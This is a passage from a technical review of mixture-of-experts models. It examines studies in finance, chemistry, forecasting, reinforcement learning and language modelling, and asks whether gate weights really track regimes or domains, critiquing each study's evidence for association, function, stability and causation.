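The volatility study by Ye and Borde, discussed earlier, makes the argument and includes comparisons detailed enough to test it. Its model forecasts how much the price of each of 1,027 US stocks will fluctuate over the next five trading days. The base network and the four experts receive 16 features of each stock, including its volatility over the past 5, 20 and 60 days. The gate also receives two regime variables: the volatility of the whole market over the past 20 days, and the volatility of the part of the stock's return that market movements do not explain.

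Ye and Borde test each model on 30 consecutive quarters between April 2018 and October 2025, which gives about 1.9 million forecasts. They develop a separate version of the model for each quarter, using the preceding two years of data, and repeat the whole procedure with 30 random seeds. The main score is a rank correlation that compares, for each day, the stocks' order by forecast volatility with their order by actual volatility. A score of 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly.

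Once the base network is frozen, the experts' corrections start at exactly zero, and the experts and gate train together on

loss = mean squared error + α · (Σₖ gₖ rₖ)² + λ · Σₖ (ḡₖ − 1/4)²

Here gₖ is the gate weight of expert k, rₖ is its correction, and ḡₖ is its average weight over the training data. The second term is the penalty on the combined correction, and the third is a load-balancing loss.

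Ye and Borde find that the largest of the trained gate's four weights averages close to 0.25, the value for an equal split, and that few forecasts rely almost entirely on one expert. The experts' weights also correlate substantially with both regime variables. Ye and Borde infer from this that the gate performs "continuous state-dependent reweighting" and does not sort the forecasts into separate regimes.

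The correlations support the association claim, with two reservations. First, they do not hold the other inputs fixed, since the stocks' own features differ between days as well as the regime variables. Second, a correlation does not measure how far the weights move. A weight that rises linearly with volatility, but only from 0.24 to 0.26, has a correlation of 1 even though only 2% of the total weight has moved. Because the weights are this close to equal and the loss keeps the corrections small, the effect on the forecast could be slight.

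We can infer little from the experts being used equally on average, because the load-balancing loss rewards it. That loss constrains only the averages, so it does not explain why the weights are nearly equal on individual forecasts. This may be partly because the experts' corrections all start at zero. While they are zero, changing the weights cannot change the forecast, so the gate learns nothing from the forecast error until the experts begin to differ.

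### Taking the regime variables away

Ye and Borde also trained a version whose gate lacks the regime variables, and several versions that pick a single expert for each forecast. If re-weighting by regime were responsible for the model's accuracy, one might expect the version without those variables to do noticeably worse.

| Version | How it combines the experts | Rank correlation | Runs with very large errors |
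|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Weighted blend; gate reads stock features and regime variables | 0.5469 | 0 of 30 |
| No regime variables | Weighted blend; gate reads stock features only | 0.5466 | 1 of 30 |
| Learned top-1 | One expert, which the gate picks | 0.5448 | 1 of 30 |
| Volatility bands | One expert for each band of volatility | 0.5447 | 1 of 30 |
| Industry sectors | One expert by the stock's sector | 0.5445 | 1 of 30 |
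| Market and stock split | One expert by market and stock-specific volatility | 0.5435 | 1 of 30 |
| Large plain network | No experts | 0.5421 | 3 of 30 |
| Standard mixture | Weighted blend without a frozen base | 0.5413 | 24 of 30 |
| Large plain network with regime variables as inputs | No experts | 0.5378 | 30 of 30 |

Removing the regime variables lowers the score from 0.5469 to 0.5466, a drop that could easily be chance. Scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.0012, so the difference between two averages over 30 seeds has a standard error of about 0.0003, about the same size as the drop.

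The regime variables may add so little because the stock features already give the gate most of the same information. Those features include the stock's 20-day volatility, and a stock's variance over 20 days is roughly the part due to the market plus the part specific to the stock. A gate without the regime variables could therefore still follow volatility, though Ye and Borde plot the weights only for the full model. The small gain from the regime variables doesn't show that re-weighting is useless. One could test whether re-weighting helps by holding the trained gate's weights at their averages and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

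The hard-routing versions score 0.0021 to 0.0034 below the full model, and all four differences are highly significant. Ye and Borde take this as evidence that smooth re-weighting works better than selecting discrete regimes. But sorting stocks by industry, which has nothing to do with whether markets are calm, did about as well as sorting them by volatility. This suggests that the blending matters more than the regimes. A blend with nearly equal weights is close to a plain average of four networks, and averaging networks often reduces error even if the weights never change. The study does not include a version with all weights fixed at 0.25, which would show whether the improvement comes from adjusting the weights or just from averaging.

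The last column of the table is easy to misread, because Ye and Borde call these runs "collapsed". The word here has nothing to do with routing collapse. It means that a run's average error on a measure called QLIKE exceeded 2:

QLIKE = σ²/σ̂² − ln(σ²/σ̂²) − 1

where σ is the actual volatility and σ̂ the forecast. The measure is zero for a perfect forecast and grows very large when the forecast is far too low. If the actual volatility is 30%, a forecast of 10% scores 5.8 while a forecast of 90% scores only 1.3. The standard mixture averaged 8,775. Plain networks, which have no gate at all, can collapse in this sense too. With the regime variables as ordinary inputs, the large one did so in all 30 runs and a smaller one in 22.

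That last result is the study's best evidence for its design, because the same two variables that ruin a plain network do no harm in the gate. This is probably because gate weights stay between 0 and 1 however extreme the inputs. An unprecedented market volatility reading can therefore only change the blend of corrections, whereas as an ordinary input it can push the forecast almost anywhere. The pattern recurred on 1,552 Japanese stocks, where the plain network with regime inputs collapsed in 28 of 30 runs and the gated model collapsed in one. Limiting the damage a variable can do is useful, but it is not the same as adapting to the regime that the variable describes.

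The timing of the gains does not establish whether the gate's adaptation produces them. The full model's advantage over the large plain network is 0.0048 overall, 0.0207 on the most volatile tenth of days and 0.0322 during the COVID crisis, but only 0.0031 within ten days of a regime change. A model that coped with change by promptly re-weighting its experts might gain most just after a regime change, although regime variables that average over 20 days will respond late. We also cannot credit the crisis gains to the gate, because the plain network lacks the frozen base and the experts as well as the gate.

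Of the other three claims, stability holds within each test quarter, when the experts are frozen, but not across the whole period, because Ye and Borde train a new model every quarter. A model tested at the end of 2020 had already trained on that spring's crash, so much of the adaptation between 2018 and 2025 may come from retraining. There is little evidence on the experts' function. A version with two experts scores 0.5466, almost the same as the version with four, which gives no sign that the model needs four distinct kinds of correction. Ye and Borde did not test causation.

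### A gate that follows reporting habits

A model from chemical engineering gives a similar result. In *From fragmented data to actionable design*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict nine yields, such as gas, liquid, wax and styrene, from plastic waste broken down by heat. They collected 282 experiments from 73 published sources. Only 31 of the experiments include measurements of all nine yields, and the largest group, 95 experiments, includes only gas, liquid and solid.

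The missing values follow patterns because laboratories choose what to measure according to their equipment and interests. Bai and colleagues treat each pattern as a regime. Their gate takes as input the experimental conditions and a mask of nine ones and zeros that marks which yields the source reported. It then divides weight among four experts, each intended for one family of patterns. The trained gate gives more weight to one expert for experiments that report only gas, liquid and solid, and to another for those that break the liquid down into gasoline, diesel and wax. Bai and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the mask captures something about the experimental context that the other inputs leave out.

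Although the gate visibly follows the mask, the model does just as well without it. The average error is 14.68 percentage points of yield with the mask in the gate and 14.65 without it. Choosing a single expert by the mask raises the error to 15.53, so soft blending looks somewhat better than hard assignment, as in the volatility study. Even that difference is uncertain, because the error varies by more than 3 points between the five test groups, each made up of sources that the model had not trained on.

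Bai and colleagues also point to balanced use of the experts. The average weights are 0.22, 0.23, 0.34 and 0.21, which gives an effective number of 3.9 experts by the entropy formula. But the training loss includes a load-balancing term and a term that rewards spreading the weight across experts in each experiment, so the balance is partly a result of the training objective.

The case supports only an association between gate weights and reporting patterns. Reporting patterns are also an unusual condition for routing to follow, since what a laboratory chose to measure does not alter the chemistry. By default, users have the finished model predict all nine yields, which sets the mask to all ones. Every query then has the same mask, so only the experimental conditions can change the routing.

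### Regimes of uncertainty

One recent forecaster allows the regimes themselves to be removed, which is a stronger test than removing information about them. *DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) presents a model that predicts a full probability distribution for each future value. Its regimes are states of uncertainty, such as calm or volatile, much like the noise levels of the 1995 model. Each forecast combines a mean that all regimes share, a structured residual (a pattern in the errors around that mean), and random noise. The gate assigns each forecast weights over 16 candidate regimes, and each regime has its own noise scale and tendency to produce extreme values.

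The same weights also determine which forecasts have related residuals. For two forecasts a and b, the assumed covariance of the residuals is

K(a, b) = Σᵣ πᵣ(a) · πᵣ(b) · Kᵣ(a, b)

where πᵣ is the gate weight of regime r and Kᵣ measures similarity within that regime. Take two regimes and set every Kᵣ to 1. If both forecasts have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the covariance is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the second forecast has the weights reversed, it is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The model thus treats errors as related mainly when the gate places both forecasts in the same regime.

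Wood and colleagues retrained the model with parts removed, using ten datasets. Cutting the 16 regimes to one raised the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the error of a whole predicted distribution, by 23.8%. Keeping the regimes but giving them all the same noise scale and tails raised it by 2.3%, with an uncertainty of 1.2 percentage points. This second result is modest evidence for the function claim, since it suggests that the differences between regimes improve the forecasts somewhat.

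The first figure, 23.8%, probably overstates the value of the regimes. A much simpler forecaster with the same encoder, one noise distribution and no regimes or structured residual was only about 4% worse than the full model. Most of the 23.8% therefore seems to come from how badly a single-regime residual fits, a problem the simpler forecaster avoids. Cutting to one regime also removes both the extra components and the gate, so it leaves open whether a mixture of 16 regimes with constant weights would have done as well, and the causation claim depends on the answer.

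The paper's headline gain is larger, a 20.3% improvement in negative log predictive density over the strongest comparable method. Percentage changes in that score are hard to interpret because its zero point is arbitrary. With one of the encoders, a fall from 0.069 to 0.052 on electrical transformer temperatures is a 25% gain, while a fall more than three times as large on the Nasdaq index, from 0.954 to 0.895, is a 6% gain.

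Wood and colleagues link regimes to events mainly by plotting the gate weights over time. In the illness data, outbreaks coincide with a regime that allows for extreme values. In the data on the pound's exchange rate, the weights change abruptly around the onset of the eurozone debt crisis. Both examples support an association between regimes and events. The illness example also fits the claim about function, because a regime with heavier tails suits the extreme values of an outbreak. But the examples were selected, and the datasets contain no regime labels to score them against.

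The plots also depend on choices made in training. Wood and colleagues tried a penalty that pushes each forecast towards a single regime. It can produce cleaner plots with more obvious changepoints, but it made the forecasts worse, so they left it out. A cleaner plot therefore does not guarantee better forecasts. The regime the model is in at a given date can also depend on how far ahead it is forecasting. On the Nasdaq data, the weights for forecasts one day ahead stay fairly steady through the COVID crash and recovery, while the weights for forecasts 24 days ahead change a great deal.

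### A new expert for the dungeon

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and conditions change partly because it reaches new situations as it improves. In *Dynamic Mixture of Experts Against Severe Distribution Shifts*, Kim (2025) trained an agent to play Craftax, a game whose stages look different and set different tasks. The agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Each mixture layer started with one expert and received a second halfway through a billion steps of play.

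Kim then plotted the router's weights in the critic's first mixture layer during one episode. When the agent entered the dungeon (the game's second stage) at step 221, most of the weight promptly moved from the old expert to the new one. Kim reports no such pattern in the other versions of the agent, and interprets the shift as different stages being allocated to the newly added experts.

The plot supports association, but only for one episode and one layer. The dungeon differs from the first stage in appearance as well as tasks, so the router may be responding to how the screen looks. Stability holds within the episode if the networks are not updated during it. Stability is doubtful over training as a whole, because the method as described does not freeze the old expert when the new one is added.

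The shift also occurs in the critic. In the training method Kim uses, the critic's estimates guide learning, but only the actor chooses actions. Re-weighting the critic's experts can improve those estimates, but it cannot by itself change how the agent behaves when it enters the dungeon. A matching shift in the actor's layer would be more relevant to behaviour.

The growing agent outperformed one that had both experts from the start, over three runs of each. Kim suggests that early training wastes capacity by overfitting to the first stages. The comparison is evidence about when to add an expert, but it does not isolate the router's effect. The agent's success came at least partly from training a new sub-model, which is not structured adaptation.

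### Weights that are beliefs by construction

Some models have gate weights that follow the context because their designer defined them that way. Poschl (2025), in *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles*, simulates an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options. In stable periods, the better option gives a reward 90% of the time and the worse one 10%. In volatile periods, the rates are 70% and 30%, and the better and worse options switch every ten trials. The agent can also ask for a hint, which is right 85% of the time.

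The agent has two "profiles", each a bundle of settings that includes a bias towards asking for hints and a level of decisiveness. Profile k has the weight

wₜ(k) = Σₛ qₜ(s) · Z(s, k)

where qₜ(s) is the agent's current belief that it is in context s, and Z records which profile belongs to which context. Here Z simply pairs the volatile context with one profile and the stable context with the other, so each weight equals a belief. Strictly speaking, this is not a mixture of experts, because the model blends the profiles' settings before choosing an action and does not combine separate outputs.

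When the context changes, the weights shift over several trials as evidence builds up. The agent asks for hints on about 64% of trials in volatile periods and 25% in stable ones. The model is designed so that the weights follow beliefs about the context (association), the profiles differ in suitable ways (function), and the profiles never change (stability). It clearly shows what regime re-weighting would look like, but because all the data are simulated, it provides no evidence that a trained network or a person works this way.

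Even here, the weights are an imperfect record of the regime. In ten simulations where the context was volatile throughout, the weight on the volatile profile stayed near 0.58 because the agent remained uncertain about the regime. An observer who saw only the weights might well conclude that the agent was facing a mix of volatile and stable periods.

Poschl also tested whether the profiles could be recovered from the agent's choices. The simulated profiles had decisiveness levels of 2 and 4, but in the run reported in detail, all five fits put both at 5, the highest value in the search. The fitted hint preferences were 6.0 and 1.0, a sixfold difference, and Poschl concludes from this that the agent adapts through its preference for hints and not through decisiveness. But the fitting procedure could only multiply the original preferences, 3.0 and 0.5, by a shared factor, so their ratio had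 to remain 6. The agreement between fits shows that the procedure is consistent, not that it finds the true profiles, and it clearly failed to recover the decisiveness levels.

### Perturbing the input

The studies so far mostly observe the gate as conditions vary, but one can also change the input deliberately and see whether the routing changes. *RPATH* (Abraha and Lucet, 2026) does this for Time-MoE-50M, a general-purpose forecasting model with 12 mixture layers, each of which has 8 experts and runs 2 per token. It blanks out one stretch of the input series at a time and records how much the weight of a chosen expert changes, which gives a saliency map of the stretches that matter to that expert's selection. It also generates counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the series intended to change the routing.

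Across 300 expert-input pairs, the saliency maps of experts in different layers had an average overlap of 0.677, measured as the area two maps share divided by the total area they cover together. Gentle alterations changed the routing in 0.3% of cases and aggressive ones in 99.7%. Abraha and Lucet conclude that the experts do not develop distinct specialisations and that several check the same structural features of the series, which makes the model reliable.

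The conclusion about experts goes beyond the measurements. A saliency map like this describes what affects an expert's selection, and two experts selected because of the same stretch of data could still compute different things from it. High overlap is also unsurprising, even though the layers share no parameters, because each layer works on hidden states from earlier layers. The overlap figure also needs a baseline, since chance alone would give about 0.33 if each map marked a random half of the series and about 0.67 if each marked a random 80%.

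The contrast between 0.3% and 99.7% also depends on which alterations count as gentle and which as aggressive. It shows that some small changes to the series leave the routing unaffected while large ones alter it, which any association between routing and regimes would require. But neither kind of alteration corresponds to a particular change of regime, so the association claim remains open for this model. The experiments show that changing the series changes the routing, but they do not test the causation claim.

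## Experiments in which the true regimes are known

Without a record of the true regimes, a gate that divides the data by regime looks much like one that uses a different division that works equally well. Such alternatives can exist because of the non-identifiability described earlier. Telling the two gates apart requires data from regimes chosen in advance or data with unmistakable labels.

Good forecasts cannot replace this check, as the earlier results on slow estimation showed, and similar experts weaken the guarantees further. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* that, for a dense mixture with the right number of experts k and normally distributed errors, the error in the individual experts is at most of the order of

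Δ^(−(2k−2)) · √(log n / n)

where n is the sample size and Δ is the smallest average distance between two experts' outputs. With four experts, halving Δ multiplies this bound by 64, while the bound on the error of the mixture's overall prediction stays the same. Under top-2 routing the factor is only 4, on the inputs where the experts are active. These are upper limits, and the real loss of accuracy may be smaller.

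### A gate that can read the regime

A gate's task is easiest when the input includes the regime's label. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested this case in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* In their simplest task, each example has two inputs and a label c, and the correct output is αc·x₁ + βc·x₂, so each label has its own rule. They trained about 20,000 models on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules, always with as many experts as rules. One kind of gate received the whole input, another received only the label, and an oracle gate used the label to assign each rule its own expert.

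To score a learned gate, they tabulated how much weight each expert received under each rule and measured the distance to the nearest table in which each rule has its own expert. Suppose expert A gets 90% of the weight under the first rule and 20% under the second, and expert B gets the rest. In the nearest such table, A gets all the weight under the first rule and B gets all of it under the second, so the absolute differences add up to 0.6. Because they used the nearest table, the score doesn't depend on how the experts are numbered.

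The oracle models usually performed best, and their advantage was largest when there were many rules. The learned gates specialised more than random ones but far less than the oracle, and this gap widened as the number of rules grew. Some experts covered two rules while others did nothing. A gate that read only the label did only slightly better than one that read everything, so detecting the regime was not the main difficulty. The gate and the experts had to be learned together, and training often ended with the rules divided unevenly among the experts. Mittal and colleagues trained with only the task loss and suggest that a load-balancing loss might help.

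### Specialists and generalists

Training the experts separately avoids this difficulty. In *A Context-aware Gated Convex Mixtures of LSTM Experts for Nonlinear System Identification*, Rajabi and Salehi used an artificial series called NARMA-10, in which each value depends on the last ten inputs and outputs. They created regimes by changing the equation's coefficients at set times. They trained each expert, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), on a single regime and then froze its parameters.

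Rajabi and Salehi then compared two ways of weighting the frozen experts. A learned gate set the weights from the recent inputs and outputs. A reactive rule lowered an expert's weight after it made large errors. They also ran both methods with experts trained on all the regimes mixed together.

| Experts | Weighting | Squared error over the whole test (× 10⁻³) | Squared error just after a switch (× 10⁻³) |
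|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on mixed regimes | Reactive rule | 1.97 | 4.07 |
| Trained on mixed regimes | Learned gate | 1.67 | 3.23 |
| Trained on separate regimes, frozen | Reactive rule | 8.18 | 8.53 |
| Trained on separate regimes, frozen | Learned gate | 1.61 | 3.27 |

The study has no separate error figure for the period before a switch. But the whole-test average includes the high errors that follow switches, so the gate's error with frozen experts must be below 1.61 the rest of the time. The error roughly doubles after a switch, probably because the inputs to the gate and the experts still include data from the old regime.

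With frozen specialists, the learned gate's error was a fifth of the reactive rule's. Rajabi and Salehi conclude that a learned gate switches between experts more effectively when the experts are specialised. They attribute the small gap in the mixed case to experts that had become generalists.

The table supports that explanation, but it also shows that specialisation did not make the gated model more accurate. The gate's error was almost the same with either set of experts. The gap widened because the reactive rule's error was four times as large with specialists, where a wrong weight causes a large error. The rule was also a weak baseline. Its error just after a switch was barely higher than its average, which suggests that it gave poor weights nearly all the time.

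The design secures the stability claim. It also gives good grounds for the function claim, because each frozen expert had trained on its own regime. The gap between the two methods shows that the weights had a large effect on the error. The evidence for association is less direct, since Rajabi and Salehi report errors but not the gate's weights in each regime.

### Averaging away the regimes

*More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (Pandey, 2026) also used data with clear regimes, but the router did not separate them. Pandey built sequences of 500 chaotic steps, 500 steps of a steady oscillation and 300 steps dominated by noise, and trained models to predict the next value. Each expert was a linear state-space model, which updates a hidden state at every step by applying an operator to it. The router blended the experts' operators instead of their outputs, so this was not a standard mixture of experts.

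Early in training, the router also learned from the true regime labels, and the loss included a balancing term throughout. The four-expert model still ended up sending almost all of the chaotic, oscillatory and noisy segments to the same expert. Its average error over five random seeds was 0.0283, against 0.0258 for a model with one expert. However, it had the lower error on two of the five seeds, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.53). Pandey describes the result as inverse scaling, meaning that a larger model does worse, but the safer conclusion is that the three extra experts brought no reliable benefit.

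Pandey offers a mathematical reason why blending operators might do harm. A stable oscillation corresponds to a complex number λ = r·e^(iθ), where r is the share of the amplitude that survives each step and θ is the angle through which the oscillation turns. If two operators have the same r but different angles, any blend of them has a smaller r. For equal weights it is

r_blend = r · |cos((θ₁ − θ₂)/2)|

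Take two experts with r = 0.99 that turn by 20° and 80° per step. Their equal blend turns by 50° per step, a frequency that belongs to neither regime, and has an r of about 0.86. After 20 steps, an oscillation would keep 82% of its amplitude under either expert alone, but only about 5% under the blend.

This can only happen while the router is blending experts, so the derivation does not directly explain the collapsed model, where the router puts all its weight on one. Pandey argues that training collapses the routing because blending incompatible operators is worse. That is plausible, but Pandey reports that blending outputs was also worse than using a single expert. In a matched comparison, the error was 0.071 with blended outputs and 0.084 with blended operators.

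Supervising the router with the true labels throughout training still left the overall error at 0.0229, against 0.0200 for a single expert. Compared with the single expert, the error was 65% lower on the chaotic segment but 65% higher on the oscillation and 17% higher on the noise. Pandey calls this oracle routing and takes the result as evidence that poor routing is not the root cause of the poor performance. However, the trained model used only two experts for the three regimes, so at least two regimes still shared one. Mittal and colleagues used a stricter oracle, in which the label itself set the routing weights.

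Pandey also trained the router alone, with the experts frozen at their starting values. The error was 0.986, about as bad as always predicting the average. This does not contradict the LSTM result, because these experts had not learned anything.

The four-expert model also failed to reproduce much of the chaotic regime's behavior, even though it cut the error on that segment by 61% in the main experiment. Pandey plotted each predicted value against the value 17 steps earlier. The true series traces a folded, intricate shape in this kind of plot, but the model's predictions traced a much smoother and smaller one. A model can lower its error in a regime by smoothing its forecasts, without capturing how the regime behaves.

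### Regimes that a mixture does recover

Mixtures can recover regimes when the experts have a suitable form. In *MODE*, Quiblier, Friedman and Ricci (2025) used experts that are polynomial equations, with a penalty that favours few terms. They generated 10,000 points from each of three systems, including a predator–prey model and a chaotic one, with half the points under each of two parameter settings. The model received the number of regimes and each point's position and velocity, but not the point's regime. Its agreement with the true regimes was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Standard clustering methods scored close to 0 on the predator–prey and chaotic systems.

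The gate in these tests gave each regime a constant weight regardless of the input, and the model assigned each point to the regime whose equation better explained its velocity. The gate weights were therefore the same in both regimes, even though the model had separated them almost perfectly. Flat expert use, as measured by gate weights, does not show that a model has missed the regimes.

Quiblier and colleagues used an input-dependent gate for a simulated cell cycle, in which cells passing through a small region leave the cycle with a probability of 0.15 per step. The gate located the region and estimated the probability at 0.11. On data from real human cells, the experts separated cycling from differentiating cells with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Training needed extra terms that rewarded confident gating and balanced use of the experts, because without them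 the gate tended to give every expert equal weight everywhere.

The order of training can also help. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that a router can learn to send each hidden cluster of inputs to its own experts when training is staged. The experts explore first, then the router learns, and finally the experts start afresh and learn only from their own cluster. Like training the LSTMs separately, this protects the experts from interference by other regimes.

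### Eight languages and a reference router

Ordinary text has no agreed correct routing, so Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a reference router in *MoE Routing Testbed*. They trained small language models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, which they chose for their different scripts. Each model had one mixture layer with 32 experts, 4 of which ran per token. The reference router reserves 4 experts for each language.

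Digits, punctuation and names appear in every language, so language is not a sensible basis for routing all tokens. When Falke and colleagues sent every token to the experts for its language, the models did worse than with learned routing. The best version beat every learned router they tested. It applied the rule to about half the tokens, those that a classifier could most confidently match to a language, and let the router choose freely for the rest. Even though the domains were known, they had to find the best division by experiment.

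They measure specialisation by routing purity:

purity = (1/E) · Σᵢ max_d (share of expert i's tokens that come from language d)

where E is the number of experts and only the language-specific tokens count. An expert that receives tokens from a single language scores 1, and one that receives all eight equally scores 0.125. Purity measures specialisation in the inputs that experts receive, which need not match differences in what they compute.

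Falke and colleagues compared 98 configurations of load balancing, varying the method, its strength and its scope (the set of tokens over which training tries to equalise expert use). Scope mattered most, because each training sequence is in one language. If training enforces perfect balance within every sequence, each language has to be spread evenly over all 32 experts, and purity is 0.125. If training balances over 64 sequences, with eight in each language, four experts can take all the Thai tokens while balance is maintained, and purity can reach 1. In both cases, each expert receives exactly 1/32 of all selections, so we cannot tell from the total counts whether the experts have specialised.

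A wider scope gave more specialisation at the same evenness of use, and the four balancing methods differed little when the scope was large. Limits on how many tokens an expert may process prevented specialisation because they penalised the temporary imbalance that a run of Thai text creates. Configurations that combined high purity with even use also tended to predict text better, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between the combined score and the error. When the same configurations were trained on an ordinary mix of text, the correlation was only −0.28.

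To check the finding in larger models, the team trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, 35 times as many as before, on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Balancing over 64 sequences gave a lower error than balancing over 16 or 4, especially on mathematics and scientific papers, although expert use was equally even in all three cases. This confirms that scope affects the quality of larger models, but it is only indirect evidence about specialisation, because ordinary text has no reference domains from which to calculate purity. *Demons in the Detail* (2025), which tested models with up to 43 billion parameters, offers more direct evidence. It compared expert selections on code, mathematics and literature, and found that balancing over the whole batch produced more specialisation by domain than balancing over small parts of it.

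### Five designs, one level of quality

The reference router shows that some divisions work better than others, but many divisions may still be equally good. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested this possibility in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, where "equifinality" means reaching the same result by different routes. They used language models with 76 to 84 million parameters and 1,024 very small experts in each layer. Their router places each token in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose learned positions, called centroids, are closest in direction to the token's. They trained five designs of this router three times each, and some alternatives once each.

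| Routing design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 12 experts in one round | 34.22 |
| Three rounds of 4 experts, with new routing after each round | 34.65 |
| 12 experts in one round, with a learned multiplier on their output | 34.10 |
| A different number of rounds in each layer | 34.60 |
| Three rounds, each with its own map into the routing space | 34.05 |
| Standard linear router | 32.76 |
| Random centroids that never change | 35.03 |
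| Fixed assignment by a hash function | 36.04 |

Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the five main designs using an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. All ten pairs passed with a margin of 0.03 in the cross-entropy loss on held-out text, or about one point of perplexity, though six of them still showed small but detectable differences. The margin is also fairly generous. The linear router's lead over the best of the five designs was 0.033, which Ternovtsii and Bilak treat as clearly outside the margin. Most of that lead disappeared when they gave their own router as many parameters as the linear one.

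The router with random centroids matters most for interpreting routing patterns. It still sends tokens with similar representations to the same experts, so its expert use would probably differ between, say, sports and legal text. But its centroids were not trained to find a useful division, and using them raised perplexity by only about one point. The experts seem to have learned to work with the division they were given. A clear difference in expert use is therefore weak evidence that the router has learned the structure of the data.

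Separate training runs also produced different experts, though with partly similar roles. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared two runs by listing the 20 words that each expert most promotes and finding its best match among the 1,024 experts in the same layer of the other run. The average overlap was 0.13 to 0.15, or about five shared words out of 20. They call this 500 times the random level, but their baseline is for a single random pair of lists. The best of 1,024 random lists would share about one word, an overlap of about 0.03, so the measured overlap is nearer five times chance.

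A routing pattern is thus best read as one trained model's way of dividing the work. Another run might perform equally well with a different division, so the pattern does not establish that the task requires this division or that the experts correspond to regimes in the data. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the designs' quality but not their expert use across kinds of text, so their results do not show how much the divisions differ.

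Despite equifinality, routing can matter within a trained model. When Ternovtsii and Bilak stopped the three-round model from choosing new experts after the first round, its perplexity rose by 7.6%, although models trained with a single round perform as well as the intact three-round model. A model can therefore depend on a routing scheme even if it could have been trained equally well without it. In a companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the same researchers blocked individual experts and showed that these can matter too.

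Equal perplexity also does not guarantee equal behaviour. On three standard benchmarks, only one of nine comparisons between designs passed an equivalence test with a margin of two percentage points, though models this small score close to chance on these benchmarks. Ternovtsii and Bilak do not extend their result to models with billions of parameters, and they note that routing design appears to matter more for image generation and structured mathematical reasoning.

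## Expert use across domains in large language models

No large language model has a reference router like the one Falke and colleagues built for eight languages, so researchers rely on the labels that come with the text. They run samples from several domains, such as code, law and medicine, through a frozen model, count how often the router in each layer selects each expert, and compare the counts. Because freezing the model secures the stability claim, these studies bear mainly on association, that is, whether expert use differs between domains and whether the domain causes the difference.

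### Counting selections by domain

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, summarise the comparison in a ratio. For expert i and domain d,

routing preference = p(d | i) / p(d)

where p(d | i) is the share of the expert's tokens that come from the domain and p(d) is the domain's share of all tokens. By Bayes' rule this equals p(i | d) / p(i), so it also gives how much more often the router selects the expert on that domain than on the corpus as a whole. If code makes up 5% of the corpus and 15% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 3 either way. An expert's ratios always average 1 when weighted by domain size. Some clustering around 1 is therefore guaranteed, and the spread carries the information.

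Other studies use a threshold to classify experts. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) classifies an expert as exclusive to a language when that language dominates the expert's selections by more than a chosen threshold, so the number of exclusive experts depends on the threshold.

Several model developers have measured expert use across domains themselves. The Mixtral report of 2024 used the Pile, a large collection of text from labelled sources such as ArXiv and GitHub. As Lasy and colleagues recount, it found little systematic variation between sources and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. The reports on DeepSeek-V3 and on OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, found markedly different expert use across domains. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that Mixtral differs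 because of sparse upcycling, in which the experts start as copies of one trained network. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral count on gpt-oss-20b, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI, using about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile sources. In the early, middle and late layers they plotted, most ratios were close to 1, but a few experts had much higher ratios on sources such as GitHub or ArXiv. They take this as evidence that experts don't each specialize in a broad domain, and I think the counts are evidence against a neat division by Pile source. But expert use can still be associated with domain without such a division, since a handful of experts with ratios of 4 would be enough to tell code from prose.

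Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, found that expert use differed more between domains in some models than in others. They had five large models answer questions from nine datasets and counted expert selections over the generated tokens, up to 1,024 per answer. Their measure of domain isolation is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one domain's pattern of expert use and those of the others. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.64 in three Qwen3 models, from 0.22 to 0.40 in DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.26 to 0.42 in GLM-4.6. In all five models, it was lowest for a general-knowledge dataset that mixes many subjects, as one would hope from such a measure.

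*DBES* also reports a "routing specialization" score, which measures how far expert use within one domain departs from even use. On medical questions, the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.99 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31. Like entropy, this score measures only concentration, so the isolation figures are the relevant ones. Comparing those figures across models is complicated because each model wrote its own answers, so the models differ in the text they processed as well as in how they route it.

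### A standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in a version of one of the same models. They looked for groups of experts that dominate regardless of domain. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the router's probabilities for all the experts, by default at the last token only, and averaged them within each domain.

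An expert becomes a candidate if it ranks in the top k in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine). Candidates are then compared on the average and variance of their rank across domains. A candidate drops out if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining candidates in each layer form its "Standing Committee".

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Committee size | Committee's share of average gate weight | Layers where that share exceeds half |
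|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% | 10 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% | 5 of 48 |

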